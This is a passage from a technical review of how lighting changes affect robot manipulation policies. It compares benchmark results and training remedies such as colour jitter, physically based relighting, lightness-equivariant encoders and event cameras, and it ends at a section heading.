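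However, a wrist camera cannot fully explain the differences in sensitivity to light. OpenVLA and the external-camera version of OpenVLA-OFT both lack one, yet they scored 4.4% and 68.2% under changed light. The OFT version starts from OpenVLA's weights but is fine-tuned differently and predicts continuous movements instead of choosing each one from 256 discrete values. Fei and colleagues did not test which of these differences made it less sensitive to light.

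Most of these tasks can also hide errors in recognising objects. The lighting variants leave the objects in place, and Fei and colleagues found that success fell sharply when they moved the target. A policy can therefore do well under unusual light if the image is just clear enough to trigger a familiar movement. The instruction also had little effect. When Fei and colleagues asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup in the same scene, the policies usually still reached for the soup. High scores under coloured light thus do not show that a policy could tell a yellow block from an orange one.

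Lighting changes also did more harm when combined with other changes. OpenVLA-OFT kept 88% of its normal success rate under changed light and 61% with a moved external camera. If the two effects were independent, it would keep 54% (0.88 × 0.61) with both. Fei and colleagues ran 2,000 trials for each pair of changes and found that success was consistently lower than independent effects would predict.

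### Newer policies in simulation and on a real robot

Policies from 2026 have nearly solved the simulated lighting tests. In *GenPA*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven policies on the final benchmark. These included π0.5 and several policies built on image or video generators, such as the team's own GenPA. All seven scored between 95% and 99% on the lighting tasks, and none scored more than 2.3 points below its result on standard LIBERO.

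OpenVLA-OFT, one of the seven, scored 95.4%. The closest match in Fei and colleagues' results, a version trained on all of LIBERO's task groups at once, scored 92.7%. Deng and colleagues had cleaned the instructions of stray text about the changes, so a small part of the older drops in score may have come from that text rather than the lighting.

They then fine-tuned four of the policy types on 600 real demonstrations of a more delicate task. One arm had to unplug a USB connector and insert it into another port within 50 seconds. For the lighting test, they replaced the room lights with the LED of a phone. Each real-world figure comes from 50 trials:

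| Policy | Simulated lighting changes | USB task, room lights | USB task, phone LED |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.7% | 74% | 24% |
| Fast-WAM | 97.1% | 68% | 18% |
| ImageWAM | 97.6% | 92% | 38% |
| GenPA | 98.0% | 92% | 52% |

Every policy lost at least 40 points under the phone LED, although the simulated results would suggest almost no loss. Adding distracting objects to the background reduced performance by at most 12 points, so the policies were robust to some changes to the image.

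Two differences probably explain most of the gap. A USB plug must align with its port to within a fraction of a millimetre, so an aiming error that would not matter when placing a bowl on a plate makes the insertion fail. A phone LED is also small, so it casts hard shadows, and weak, so a real camera adds noise or blur when it compensates for the dim light. The test changed the strength, direction and probably the tint of the light together, so its results cannot show which change caused the failures.

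### Very good results with a banana and a bowl

Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) reach a much more favourable conclusion in *RoboLab*, a realistic simulation benchmark developed mainly at NVIDIA for policies trained on real robots. All the policies had been fine-tuned on DROID, a large collection of real demonstrations from many rooms, so they had not been trained on the simulator or its lighting.

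The lighting tests used two simple tasks, putting a banana in a bowl and putting a banana and a cube in a bowl. Yang and colleagues changed the colour temperature, varied the intensity by a factor of 500 and added a strong directional lamp that made the moving robot cast shadows. They describe the policies as robust, with success rates of 90 to 100%. The full results support this only for π0.5:

| Light | π0.5 | π0-FAST | π0 |
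|---|---|---|---|
| Changed colour | 96.7% | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| Moving shadows | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Dim | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Overexposed | 100% | 100% | 0% |

π0-FAST, a variant of π0 that encodes movements differently, fell to 70% in dim light. π0 failed in most conditions, but light may not have been the cause, since it also succeeded in only about a fifth of attempts when the objects had moved. Its best result, oddly, was in dim light. The comparison has no row for standard light, so the size of any loss is unknown.

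The samples also seem small. The percentages are consistent with 30 attempts per policy for colour and as few as 10 for each of the other conditions. Yang and colleagues estimate that a 90% score from 10 attempts is uncertain by about 19 percentage points either way, and they recommend at least 100 attempts before drawing conclusions about a single task.

With a fixed exposure, a 500-fold cut in lamp intensity would reduce a white surface just below clipping to a stored value of about 7 out of 255 and leave most other objects nearly black. Success at both ends of the 500-fold range therefore suggests that the images varied less than the lamps did, perhaps because the renderer adjusted the images' brightness or because standard light was somewhere in the middle of the range.

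Even with these reservations, π0.5's results are strong evidence that a broadly trained VLA can find a distinctive object under lights it did not train on, including when its own arm casts a shadow. They are weaker evidence about difficult tasks, because a banana is easy to recognise by its shape and putting it in a bowl allows an error of a centimetre or two. On the full benchmark of 120 tasks under standard light, π0.5 succeeded in 28% of attempts, and in 23.8% when the task involved recognising colours.

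### Coloured lamps and lettered blocks

Telling similar objects apart is harder under coloured light. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Thinking VLA*, using a two-armed robot with an overhead camera and one on each wrist. Their model, ThinkingVLA, writes a short plan, generates a picture of the expected next state and describes how to reach it before it outputs a movement. They fine-tuned it on 50 demonstrations per task, then lit the workspace with a blue, red, pink, green or warm white LED.

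Each task had 20 trials in normal light and 25 under the LED, five per colour. The last column gives the result for π0.5, which was the second-best policy on every task under the LED:

| Task | ThinkingVLA, normal light | ThinkingVLA, coloured light | π0.5, coloured light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hang a cup on a rack | 90% | 68% | 40% |
| Place two of three differently shaped blocks | 85% | 80% | 60% |
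| Arrange lettered blocks to spell CORL | 90% | 48% | 32% |
| Make breakfast (plate, bread, drink) | 70% | 52% | 28% |
| Complete an equation with digit blocks | 90% | 68% | 56% |

ThinkingVLA lost 42 points when picking blocks by letter but only 5 when picking them by shape. A coloured lamp changes the contrast between a printed letter and its background but leaves the block's outline mostly intact. Lu and colleagues say the letter and digit tasks suffered most, but the digit task lost no more than hanging a cup, which requires no choice between objects. With so few trials, chance could explain the losses of 22 points (*p* ≈ 0.15), but it is unlikely to explain the loss on the lettered blocks (*p* ≈ 0.004).

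π0.5 also lost ground. In normal light it had scored 60% on breakfast and 80% on the equation, so it lost 32 and 24 points. Lu and colleagues credit their model's advantage partly to the generated picture, which they expect to vary less with the light than the camera image does. But UP-VLA, another policy that predicts images, never completed either of these tasks under the coloured lamps. The advantage may therefore come from the training or from the written reasoning instead. Lu and colleagues published only totals over the five colours, so the results do not show whether pure red light was worse than warm white, as one would expect.

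### Lost information and unused information

A policy can fail under a new light because the image no longer contains the information the task requires, or because the policy doesn't use information that is still there. More training can help only in the second case. If two different scenes produce the same images, and the joint positions and instruction are also the same, the policy has no basis for choosing different movements.

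Lighting can remove information from an image in stages. Suppose that under white light, a red letter has linear RGB values of (0.60, 0.10, 0.10) and the white block behind it has values of (0.80, 0.80, 0.80). The letter stands out clearly because the block is eight times as bright in the green and blue channels. Under a purely red lamp, the values become (0.60, 0, 0) and (0.80, 0, 0), so the letter is only a quarter darker than the block but still distinguishable. If the red light doubles and the exposure stays the same, both clip at (1.00, 0, 0) and the letter can no longer be distinguished from the block.

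Darkness removes information more gradually. If two surfaces differ by one grey level and the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of two, a rule that judges pixels one at a time will be wrong about 40% of the time, even with the best threshold. The average of 400 pixels has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the same difference is easy to detect. A neural network can learn to average in this way, which is one reason it can find objects in images where a colour rule fails. The calculation assumes that the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, and video compression can remove such faint differences.

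The policy's own software can also discard detail. Pham and colleagues shrank images from 640 × 480 pixels to fit into a 224 × 224 square, a common input size, which reduces a letter 20 pixels wide to 7. At that size, the letter may be readable with strong contrast but not under a coloured lamp. A person would have no trouble reading it in the camera's full-size picture, so any check by eye should use the smaller image that the policy receives.

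In several of the failures above, the policy did not use information that was available in the image. Halving the light lowers a stored pixel value of 150 to about 109, which leaves a red cube clearly visible, yet it doubled the error of Jin and colleagues' policy. In the first LIBERO-Plus analysis, OpenVLA failed in almost all the lighting variants, while another policy with only an external camera solved 68%, so most of those images must have contained enough information for the task.

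The USB test provides similar but less certain evidence. Under the phone LED, GenPA kept 57% of its normal success rate and π0.5 kept 32%. If their camera images were equally good, some of π0.5's failures came from the model. Attempts that every policy failed are harder to interpret, because the images may have lacked the necessary information or the policies may share a weakness.

### The earlier failures, one by one

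The table compares a well-trained VLA with a hand-written colour pipeline:

| Failure of the colour pipeline | Effect of using a VLA | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Object misses the threshold | Removes it | The gripper closes beside the object |
| One colour passes for another | Keeps it if the task depends on colour | The robot picks up the wrong object |
| Shadow passes for an object | Reduces it | Strong, unfamiliar shadows shift the aim |
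| Image clips | Keeps it, often with less harm | Details disappear that the task requires |
| Camera readjusts itself | Reduces it if training used the same camera mode | New objects in view trigger unfamiliar changes |

**Missed thresholds.** A VLA has no hue range, so a yellow block stays in its input when the block's OpenCV hue moves from 26 to 40. Its response to a gradual change in light is usually gradual too. But a policy normally outputs a movement for every image, so software has no empty mask to check. This is how Jin and colleagues' arm could continue to the stack with an empty gripper.

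**Confused colours.** A VLA, like a learned detector, can in principle use the rest of the image to tell a yellow block under warm light from an orange one. In the first section's example, a white table in the same view would also have turned yellowish, with its red-to-green ratio rising from 1 to 1.25. A wrist-camera close-up that shows only the block lacks this clue.

None of these experiments shows that VLAs make such a correction reliably. The simulated lighting tests rarely require it, and π0.5's low score on RoboLab's colour tasks comes from tests under standard light. A VLA that sorts by colour alone therefore needs the same steady lamps or reference colour as a learned detector. If the objects also differ in shape, naming the shape in the instruction gives the policy a cue that remains usable under most lighting changes.

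**Shadows.** An end-to-end policy has no mask that could merge a shadow with an object, and π0.5 succeeded in every RoboLab attempt with moving shadows. Policies with narrower training are more vulnerable. Dobb-E stopped failing at the air fryer when the researchers used lighting to remove the arm's shadow, and Jin and colleagues' policy completed only 2 of 20 stacks when weaker light from one side changed the shadows and shading. A VLA fine-tuned on a few dozen demonstrations under one lamp may perform anywhere between these results.

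**Clipped images.** A policy cannot recover the letter that disappeared in the overexposed red light, but it may not need to if the object's outline remains or another camera has a better view. The black-frame test, an extreme case, removed everything from the external image, and some policies still succeeded in about half to two thirds of attempts. A wrist camera is therefore a useful backup when glare affects the external view, provided that the same lamp does not also overexpose the close-up.

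**Camera readjustment.** If the camera was in automatic mode during the demonstrations, the recordings already include the darkening that occurs when a white gripper enters the view. The policy can then learn to tolerate this darkening, and the camera's adjustment protects the policy from larger changes in room light.

This protection does not extend to adjustments that never occurred in training. For example, a large red bin can cause automatic white balance to give the image a bluish-green cast, which changes the policy's input much as a change in lamp colour would. Jin and colleagues' test with less blue light suggests that a narrowly trained policy could then miss objects it normally finds, but no experiment has yet isolated this effect in a VLA.

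## Training policies to tolerate lighting changes

If a policy fails under new lighting but the image still contains the information the task needs, developers can change the training data, the image the policy receives or the network that processes it. If the camera never recorded the information, only better lighting or a different sensor can help. The studies below used different lamps, tasks and camera settings, so comparing their success rates makes little sense.

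### Colour jitter

Colour jitter is the cheapest remedy. During training, the software randomly changes the brightness, contrast, saturation or hue of the images but keeps the recorded movements the same. A change of brightness, contrast or tint amounts to

$$f'_c(x) = a_c\,f_c(x) + b_c$$

where *a* and *b* are random numbers for each colour channel *c*. As with domain randomisation for detectors, this teaches the policy to rely less on tint and brightness.

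Because *a* and *b* do not depend on the position *x*, pixels that are equal before the change stay equal after it. Jitter can darken a plain table from 150 to 110 everywhere, but it cannot add a shadow, which would leave 150 in one place and 90 in another. It can make a recorded shadow fainter or darker, but it cannot move the shadow to the other side of an object or shift a highlight.

As with detectors, too much variation can make colours ambiguous. Gains of 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5 change the yellow surface used in earlier sections from (0.50, 0.45, 0.10) to about (0.25, 0.68, 0.15), which is green.

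### Physically based relighting

To create new shading and highlights, software needs to know the scene's shape and materials. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Physically-Based Lighting Generation for Robotic Manipulation*, estimate these from existing demonstrations with a system called RoLight. (Jin later led the RoboLight cube-stacking experiments.)

RoLight starts with the first frame of a demonstration. A pretrained network predicts each pixel's base colour, roughness, metallic quality, distance and surface direction. The software renders an image from these predictions and adjusts them until the result resembles the real frame. It then renders the frame again under a new light, which it takes from an environment map, a picture of how much light arrives from each direction. The new pixel value is

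$$I^*_0 = \int_\Omega M(\omega)\,\lambda(\omega)\,(\omega\cdot N)\,d\omega$$

where λ is the light arriving from direction ω, *M* describes how the surface reflects it and *N* is the direction the surface faces. Surfaces that face the new lamp become brighter and those that face away become darker, which colour jitter cannot achieve.

Finally, a video generator applies the new lighting to the remaining frames. The recorded robot positions and movements stay the same, so the result is a new demonstration of the same movement under different lighting. Rendering a 61-frame demonstration frame by frame would take about ten hours, whereas RoLight needs ten minutes for the first frame and 20 seconds for each new light. However, only the first frame's lighting is physically based. In later frames, the video generator estimates where the moving arm's shadow falls.

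Jin and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm with one external camera and 200 demonstrations in white light. One task was to put a plastic pear on a plate, and the other was to place a square nut on a peg. They relit ten demonstrations per task to imitate each of six test lights and added the 60 results to the training data. The table shows the share of 20 attempts that each policy completed, with the pear first and the nut second:

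| Light | No jitter | Colour jitter | RoLight |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, as in training | 60% / 85% | – | – |
| Strong side light | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 40% |
| Blue light on part of the scene | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 20% / 45% |
| Dim | 50% / 55% | 10% / 45% | 40% / 80% |
| Pure red | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Pure green | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 10% |
| Pure blue | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 5% / 0% |

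Under side light, colour jitter raised the share of attempts in which the arm reached the pear from 0% to 30%, and the nut from 0% to 15%. The arm still never completed the task under side light, and in dim light jitter lowered success with the pear from 50% to 10%.

Under light of pure colours, the RoLight policy reached the object in 60 to 100% of attempts, but then often hovered just above it with the gripper open. Jin and colleagues suspect that strong reflections from the 4,600-lux lamp, which the relit images did not reproduce, caused this. Their environment maps had only 32 × 16 pixels, too few to represent a small lamp, so the generated light was more diffuse than the real light and the side shadows were weaker.

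The published gain of 38.75 percentage points over training without jitter is based on a score that gives equal weight to reaching the object and completing the task. The average completion rate under the six lights rose from 9% to 20%. The policy had also trained on approximations of every test light, so the results do not show how it would perform under unanticipated lighting.

### Generated scenes and new backgrounds

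Gaussian splatting represents a scene as many small coloured blobs in three dimensions, which software fits to photographs from many angles. RoboSplat, the system that Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Novel Demonstration Generation with Gaussian Splatting Enables Robust One-Shot Manipulation*, uses such a scene to turn one demonstration into thousands. It can move the objects, swap the background or render the scene from another camera position.

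RoboSplat varies lighting much more simply. It multiplies each colour channel of every blob by a random gain between 0.3 and 1.8, adds an offset between −0.3 and 0.3, and adds a little noise to each blob separately. Apart from the noise, this is colour jitter applied to a three-dimensional scene. The software does not calculate how light travels, so it creates no new shadows or highlights.

The resulting policies succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on average across three tasks and five lighting conditions, including a light that flashed red and blue four times a second. They did much better than policies trained on 200 real demonstrations, with or without colour jitter. Some of that advantage may come from the size of the training set, which had 3,200 generated demonstrations with many object positions. But policies trained on 1,800 generated demonstrations without colour changes also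 did much worse, so the colour changes probably helped. Generating a demonstration took 0.64 seconds on average, while a person took 19 seconds to record a real one.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboAug*, leave the light on the objects alone and replace everything around them. A person draws boxes around the relevant objects in one frame per task. Software then finds the same objects in the other demonstrations, cuts them out along with the robot and places them on generated backgrounds:

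$$I_{\text{aug}} = M\,I + (1-M)\,I_{\text{bg}}$$

where the mask *M* is 1 on the robot and objects and 0 elsewhere. An extra training term, the region-contrastive loss, makes the network's features for the same object more alike across images and its features for different objects less alike.

Changing the background can help with lighting because a policy that ignores the table also ignores much of the light's effect on it. It should also weaken any reliance on the arm's shadow, which falls mostly on the table, outside the mask, and so disappears from the generated images. But the objects always appear under their original light, so the policy cannot learn from these images what a yellow block looks like under a blue lamp.

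RoboAug succeeded in 75% of attempts to open a pot and put corn inside under 20 new lighting conditions, compared with 30% for GenAug, an older background-changing method. On LIBERO-Plus's lighting tests, RoboAug raised the success rate of an ACT policy from 78.9% to 89.6%. When Wang and colleagues changed the background, clutter and lighting together, success on two tasks was 15% without the contrastive loss or new backgrounds, 33% with the loss alone, 55% with new backgrounds alone and 68% with both.

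Wang and colleagues varied the number of generated copies per demonstration on one task. About five copies worked best, and more than 15 reduced success. Generating a 200-frame copy takes about 0.2 GPU-hours, so five copies of each of 50 demonstrations of that length would take about 50 GPU-hours.

### Enhancing the image before it reaches the policy

Another approach leaves the policy as it is and tries to make a dark image look normal. Zero-DCE, a small pretrained enhancement network, applies the following step eight times to each pixel value *x* between 0 and 1:

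$$x \leftarrow x + A\,(x^2 - x)$$

The network outputs a value of *A* for each pixel, and a negative *A* brightens the pixel. If *A* stays at −0.3, a pixel value of 0.50 rises to 0.93 after eight steps. This may help in a dark image, but in a well-exposed one it moves the pixel far from the values in the training data.

In *Color Equivariant Representations Enable Illumination Robust Diffusion Policies*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used Zero-DCE to enhance the images fed to a trained Diffusion Policy on a real arm. In normal light, enhancement lowered success from 87% to 10%. In dimmer light, success was 20% with enhancement and 23% without. In simulation, enhancement lowered success from 87.3% to 58.4% in normal light, but raised it from 44.3% to 74.2% when the researchers darkened every image by the same amount.

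Enhancing images only in dim light would avoid the loss in normal light, but it would have brought no gain on the real arm. The test also put enhancement at a disadvantage because the policy had trained only on unenhanced images. Enhancing the training images in the same way would remove this mismatch, but Yang and colleagues did not try it.

Stem-OB alters the training images but not the live ones. It encodes each training image with an image generator, adds noise and decodes the result, to suppress details of appearance while keeping the layout of the scene. In a test on a real arm, the success rate was 83% in normal light and 20% in dimmer light, so the method did not help with the lighting change.

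### Building tolerance to brightness into the network

Yang and colleagues' method, CARROT, replaces the image encoder of Diffusion Policy with one whose output stays exactly the same under certain changes in brightness. It works with lightness, the average of a pixel's largest and smallest colour channel values, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The encoder makes eight versions of each image, including the original, at lightness steps of 0.25. A value that would rise above 1 turns back, so 1.15 becomes 0.85, and a value that would fall below 0 turns back in the same way. After eight steps, every pixel has returned to its starting value, so the versions form a ring. The table follows two pixels around the ring, before and after the image becomes darker by 0.25:

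| Pixel | Lightness in the eight versions |
|---|---|
| First pixel, before | 0.40, 0.65, 0.90, 0.85, 0.60, 0.35, 0.10, 0.15 |
| First pixel, after | 0.15, 0.40, 0.65, 0.90, 0.85, 0.60, 0.35, 0.10 |
| Second pixel, before | 0.20, 0.45, 0.70, 0.95, 0.80, 0.55, 0.30, 0.05 |
| Second pixel, after (clipped to 0) | 0.00, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75, 1.00, 0.75, 0.50, 0.25 |

Darkening moves the first pixel's eight numbers one place but leaves their values the same. The second pixel would have dropped to −0.05, but it clips at 0, and its new list shares no numbers with the old one.

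The network's layers preserve this order. If *r* and *s* number the versions around the ring, a layer computes

$$f'(s) = \sum_{r} \psi(s-r) * f(r)$$

where the asterisk means applying a filter across the image. The choice of filter ψ depends only on how far apart two versions are on the ring, so if all the inputs move one place along, the outputs do too. At the end, the network keeps the largest value at each image position *x*:

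$$\bar f(x) = \max_{r}\, f(r,x)$$

The largest of eight numbers does not depend on their order, so the darkening does not change the result. The network takes this maximum separately at each position, so it still records where objects are. It then reduces each map to an average position, as the standard encoder in the previous section does.

To check the calculation, Yang and colleagues took images whose lightness stayed between 0.25 and 0.75 and shifted that lightness by 0.25. On coordinates from −1 to 1, CARROT's average positions moved by at most 0.00005, while the ordinary encoder's typically moved by 0.23.

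The guarantee applies only if every pixel's lightness changes by the same multiple of 0.25 and no pixel clips. Real lamps rarely change lightness this uniformly. For example, halving the light lowers a linear lightness of 0.80 by 0.40 but one of 0.40 by only 0.20, so even a dimmed lamp falls outside the guarantee, and a shadow falls further outside. For such changes, the mathematics only limits how much the encoder's output can move, in proportion to how far the change is from a uniform shift. Experiments are needed to show whether that limit is enough for a robot.

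In simulation, Yang and colleagues trained separate policies for 30 LIBERO tasks, each on 50 demonstrations in normal light. The jitter column refers to random shifts of lightness only:

| Test | Diffusion Policy | With jitter | With Zero-DCE | CARROT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal light | 87.3% | – | 58.4% | 88.1% |
| Uniform darkening with clipping | 44.3% | 55.1% | 74.2% | 78.8% |
| LIBERO-Plus lighting | 40.9% | 51.3% | 56.9% | 70.2% |
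| LIBERO-Plus variants with added shadows | 39.9% | 50.0% | 52.8% | 69.1% |

One variant can change several properties of the light at once, so the last row does not isolate the effect of shadows. CARROT scored 70.1%, 69.8% and 69.6% on the variants that changed intensity, direction and highlights respectively, which suggests that these groups overlap heavily. The method does still help when shadows are among the changes.

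On one group of ten tasks, CARROT trained on 10 demonstrations per task did better under changed light than Diffusion Policy trained on 50, so extra demonstrations under the same light did not make up the difference. On the same group, Yang and colleagues compared other ways of using the eight versions. Diffusion Policy scored 28.0%. Training its ordinary encoder on all eight versions raised this to 57.1% but took about three times as long as training CARROT. A network that processed the versions separately before taking the maximum scored 62.3%, and CARROT scored 71.7%. That network has the same exact guarantee as CARROT, so the guarantee cannot explain CARROT's lead of about nine points. Each method had only three training runs, so some of that lead may be due to chance.

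For the real-world test, the robot put a cherry in a bowl, moved a red beanbag but not a blue one, and wiped a red mark but not a green one. Yang and colleagues recorded 40 demonstrations per task under ceiling lights, then switched to dimmer lamps at the sides. They kept exposure, gain and white balance locked, so the average lightness of the table fell by 27% in the external camera and 35% in the wrist camera. Each figure covers 30 attempts:

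| Policy | Normal light | Dimmer side light |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 87% | 23% |
| Point cloud without colour | 53% | 53% |
| Point cloud with colour | 90% | 43% |
| CARROT | 87% | 73% |

Chance variation between attempts is very unlikely to explain the difference between CARROT and Diffusion Policy in dimmer light (*p* < 0.001), and the person who judged success did not know which policy was running. But Yang and colleagues trained each policy only once per task, so they did not measure how much results vary between training runs.

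A point cloud is the set of 3D positions that a depth camera measures. Without colour, the point-cloud policy did well with the cherry in both lights (100% and 90%) but succeeded in only 30 to 40% of attempts at the other two tasks because it could not tell red from blue or green. When Yang and colleagues added colour to the points, the policy solved these tasks in normal light but often chose the wrong object in dimmer light. Diffusion Policy usually moved to the right object and then failed to grip it, much as it did in the RoboLight tests.

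Automatic exposure would probably have compensated for part of the lost light, as it did in Cowling's cameras. Yang and colleagues did not compare CARROT with this simpler remedy, nor did they test CARROT inside a pretrained VLA. CARROT also has no mechanism for handling changes in the light's colour.

### Event cameras

All these remedies still depend on what an ordinary camera records during an exposure. An event camera has no exposure in this sense. Each pixel works independently and sends a signal, called an event, when the logarithm of its brightness has changed by more than a threshold θ since its last event:

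$$\left|\log I(x,t) - \log I(x,t_{\text{last}})\right| \ge \theta$$

If the room light falls to a fraction *k* of its original level, both terms change by log *k*, and the changes cancel. When the edge between a block and a table half as bright moves across a pixel, it therefore triggers about the same events in dim light as in bright light, until noise becomes too strong.

Each event from an event camera records whether a pixel became brighter or darker, but not how bright it is. When nothing moves and the light is steady, the camera records almost nothing. Moving shadows also trigger events, and flickering lamps can too. Event cameras therefore supplement ordinary cameras, which still provide colour and most of the information for recognising objects.

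*Event-VLA* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines ordinary images with data from an event camera. A pretrained VLA processes the image and the instruction as usual. The system converts the last 40 milliseconds of events into three maps, which show very recent changes, locally prominent changes and the total number of events. It adds this information only after the VLA has processed the image, just before computing the movement, so the events do not disturb what the VLA has already learned.

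On a real arm, Liu and colleagues ran 40 attempts per lighting condition, spread over four tasks:

| Policy | Normal light | Low light | Near dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 75.0% | 55.0% | 15.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 70.0% | 57.5% | 12.5% |
| Event-VLA | 72.5% | 70.0% | 52.5% |

Event-VLA lost little performance in normal light and did much better in near darkness, though it still failed almost half its attempts in near darkness. In simulation with severely darkened images, it scored 95.6%, compared with 60.6% without event input. The software that generated the simulated events may not reproduce a real sensor's noise and calibration errors, which may be one reason the real results were lower. The event input added about 2 milliseconds to a 162-millisecond calculation.

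*E-VLA* (Zhai, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested a cheaper arm with a single wrist camera that records both events and ordinary images. At 20 lux, a policy that used only the images never completed a pick-and-place task. Drawing recent events over the image raised success to 60%, and using a small additional network for the events raised it to 90%. The wrist position helps because the camera's movement produces events even when the objects are still.

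The image-only result of 0% depends on the camera settings. Zhai and colleagues kept the gain fixed and normally used a 10-millisecond exposure, so the image became nearly black in dim light. Automatic exposure might have prevented this, as it did in Cowling's test. Events also help when a longer exposure blurs the image. On a sorting task with images blurred to imitate a one-second exposure, using events raised success from 5% to 32.5%.

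### Choosing a remedy

The table gives the costs that these studies measured. A dash means that there is no comparable figure, and the delays come from different computers:

| Remedy | Data or equipment | Added delay | Success in normal light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour jitter | No new recordings | None | – |
| RoLight | About 12 minutes of computing per demonstration for six lights | None | – |
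| RoboAug | One labelled frame per task; 0.2 GPU-hours per copy | – | – |
| Zero-DCE | Pretrained network | 4 ms | 10% instead of 87% |
| CARROT | New training, no new recordings | 5 ms | 87%, unchanged |
| Point cloud without colour | Depth camera | 10 ms | 53% instead of 87% |
| Event-VLA | Event camera and synchronised recordings | 2 ms | 72.5%, against 70–75% for ordinary VLAs |

When the light changes in strength, automatic exposure or a brighter lamp is the first thing to try, provided the demonstrations used the same camera mode. If the camera has to stay locked, an encoder like CARROT's is the best-supported option. An event camera is worth its cost only where nobody can add a lamp and the robot must work in near darkness or move so fast that images blur.

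Training remedies are weakest for changes of colour, so steady lamps and a fixed white balance are safer. CARROT does not cover colour changes, and RoLight's policies almost never completed a task under pure red, green or blue light. Yang and colleagues also tried jitter that shifts only the white balance, between warm and cool light. It raised success on LIBERO-Plus lighting tests from 40.9% to 45.2%. That gain is no larger than the usual variation between training runs, though many of the tests changed more than colour.

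When light comes from a new direction, shadows and highlights move, so the policy needs training images that show them in their new places. If the builder knows the lamps and has access to them, recording new demonstrations is probably easier than relighting existing ones. At RoboSplat's average of 19 seconds per real demonstration, ten demonstrations under each of six lights would take about 19 minutes, plus the time to rearrange the lamps and objects. RoLight would need about two hours of computing for the same number, and its shadows would be less accurate. Relighting makes more sense for a large existing dataset, or when the robot will work under lamps that the builder cannot set up in advance.

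## Testing a robot under changed light

Two benchmark studies seem to disagree about how much lighting matters. *THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the three most damaging of 14 changes to a scene, while *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that it is among the easier changes to handle. Both studies predate π0.5 and most other current VLAs, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. Their disagreement is still useful because a lighting test can control most of its likely causes.

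### Two studies with different rankings

Pumacay and colleagues trained each policy on 20 simulated tasks, with 100 demonstrations per task, all under the same light. They then tested it in 25 episodes per task for each change. For the lighting change, they gave all three lamps a new random colour. Two of the policies, PerAct and RVT, used depth as well as colour to build a three-dimensional model of the scene.

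Xie and colleagues worked with a real robot and a simulator. The real robot used a camera in its head and picked up named objects, such as a Pepsi can or a green bag of crisps. Its policy had learned from over 115,000 demonstrations, with random cropping and colour changes during training. To test lighting, they used bright LED lamps with coloured filters to add tints and new shadows.

The table shows success rates for the changes that both studies tested. The first two columns are averages of Pumacay and colleagues' results for the 20 tasks:

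| Change | PerAct, simulated | RVT, simulated | Xie and colleagues, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 43.6% | 91.7% |
| Lighting | 29.1% | 34.0% | 83.3% |
| Distracting objects | 27.1% | 18.8% | 80.6% |
| Background | 33.5% | 46.4% | 88.9% |
| Table texture | 23.2% | 45.2% | 52.8% |
| Camera position | 36.3% | 42.2% | 45.8% |

Changed lighting lowered success by similar amounts: 5 percentage points for PerAct, 10 for RVT and 8 for the real robot. Its rank among the tested changes differs largely because the effects of the other changes varied. Moving the camera hardly affected PerAct and RVT, which rebuild the scene in three dimensions. It halved the real robot's success because every demonstration had used the same head position, and that 46-point loss makes the robot's loss from lighting look mild by comparison.

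Low starting scores also distort the comparison. Pumacay and colleagues ranked changes by the percentage of successes lost, and two of their other policies succeeded in only about 3% of episodes before anything changed. One of these, MVP, fell from 3.4% to 1.6% under new light, a drop of only 1.8 percentage points that counts as losing more than half of its successes.

The real-robot figure is also uncertain. It is consistent with 11 successes in 12 attempts under the original light and 20 in 24 under the two new lights. For those counts, the 95% interval for the change in success rate runs from a loss of 29 percentage points to a gain of 21.

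### Testing the explanations

Cowling suggests that the camera explains part of the disagreement. A simulator usually changes the image directly, whereas a real camera adjusts its exposure and white balance before the policy receives the image. The camera cannot explain all of it, because Xie and colleagues also found lighting among the easier changes in their simulator. Pumacay and colleagues repeated four tasks on a real arm with a colour-changing spotlight, and success under new light was within 5 points of the simulated result.

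Two newer experiments give stronger evidence that the camera matters. With Cowling's automatic cameras, an 11.5-fold drop in room light made the images only 3% and 19% darker, and the success rate hardly changed. With the locked cameras that Yang and colleagues used to test CARROT, dimmer side lamps made the images 27% and 35% darker, and Diffusion Policy's success rate fell from 0.87 to 0.23.

By the gamma formula in Cowling's experiment, the darker CARROT images correspond to roughly 50% and 60% less light, so the smaller change in room light did far more harm. The policy type is unlikely to explain the contrast, because Cowling's Diffusion Policy, which had also learned from only a few dozen demonstrations, did no worse in low light. The camera settings are the most likely cause, but this is unproven because the robots, tasks and lamps also differed.

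The two older studies also changed the lighting by different amounts and in different ways. Pumacay and colleagues drew a random value between 0 and 0.5 for each colour channel of the lamps. If the three draws were independent, the strongest channel was at least twice the weakest in three quarters of cases, which is a tint at least as strong as the warm afternoon light in the first section. Xie and colleagues drew the brightness settings in their simulator from 0.2 to 0.8, so the scene was never close to dark.

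Training probably mattered more. Xie and colleagues trained their simulated policies in 5 to 100 environments, while Pumacay and colleagues trained theirs under only one kind of light. New conditions lowered the scores of Xie and colleagues' policies by up to 40 points after training in 5 environments, depending on the type of change. The drop was less than 10 points for every type when they trained in 100.

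Whether a task needs colour does not fully explain why the results disagree. In the CARROT experiment, picking up a cherry required no choice between colours, yet Diffusion Policy fell from 9 successes in 10 to 2 under changed light. Wrist cameras do not explain the disagreement either. Diffusion Policy had a wrist camera and still failed most trials, while Xie and colleagues' robot relied on its head camera and lost little performance.

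### The policy alone or the whole system

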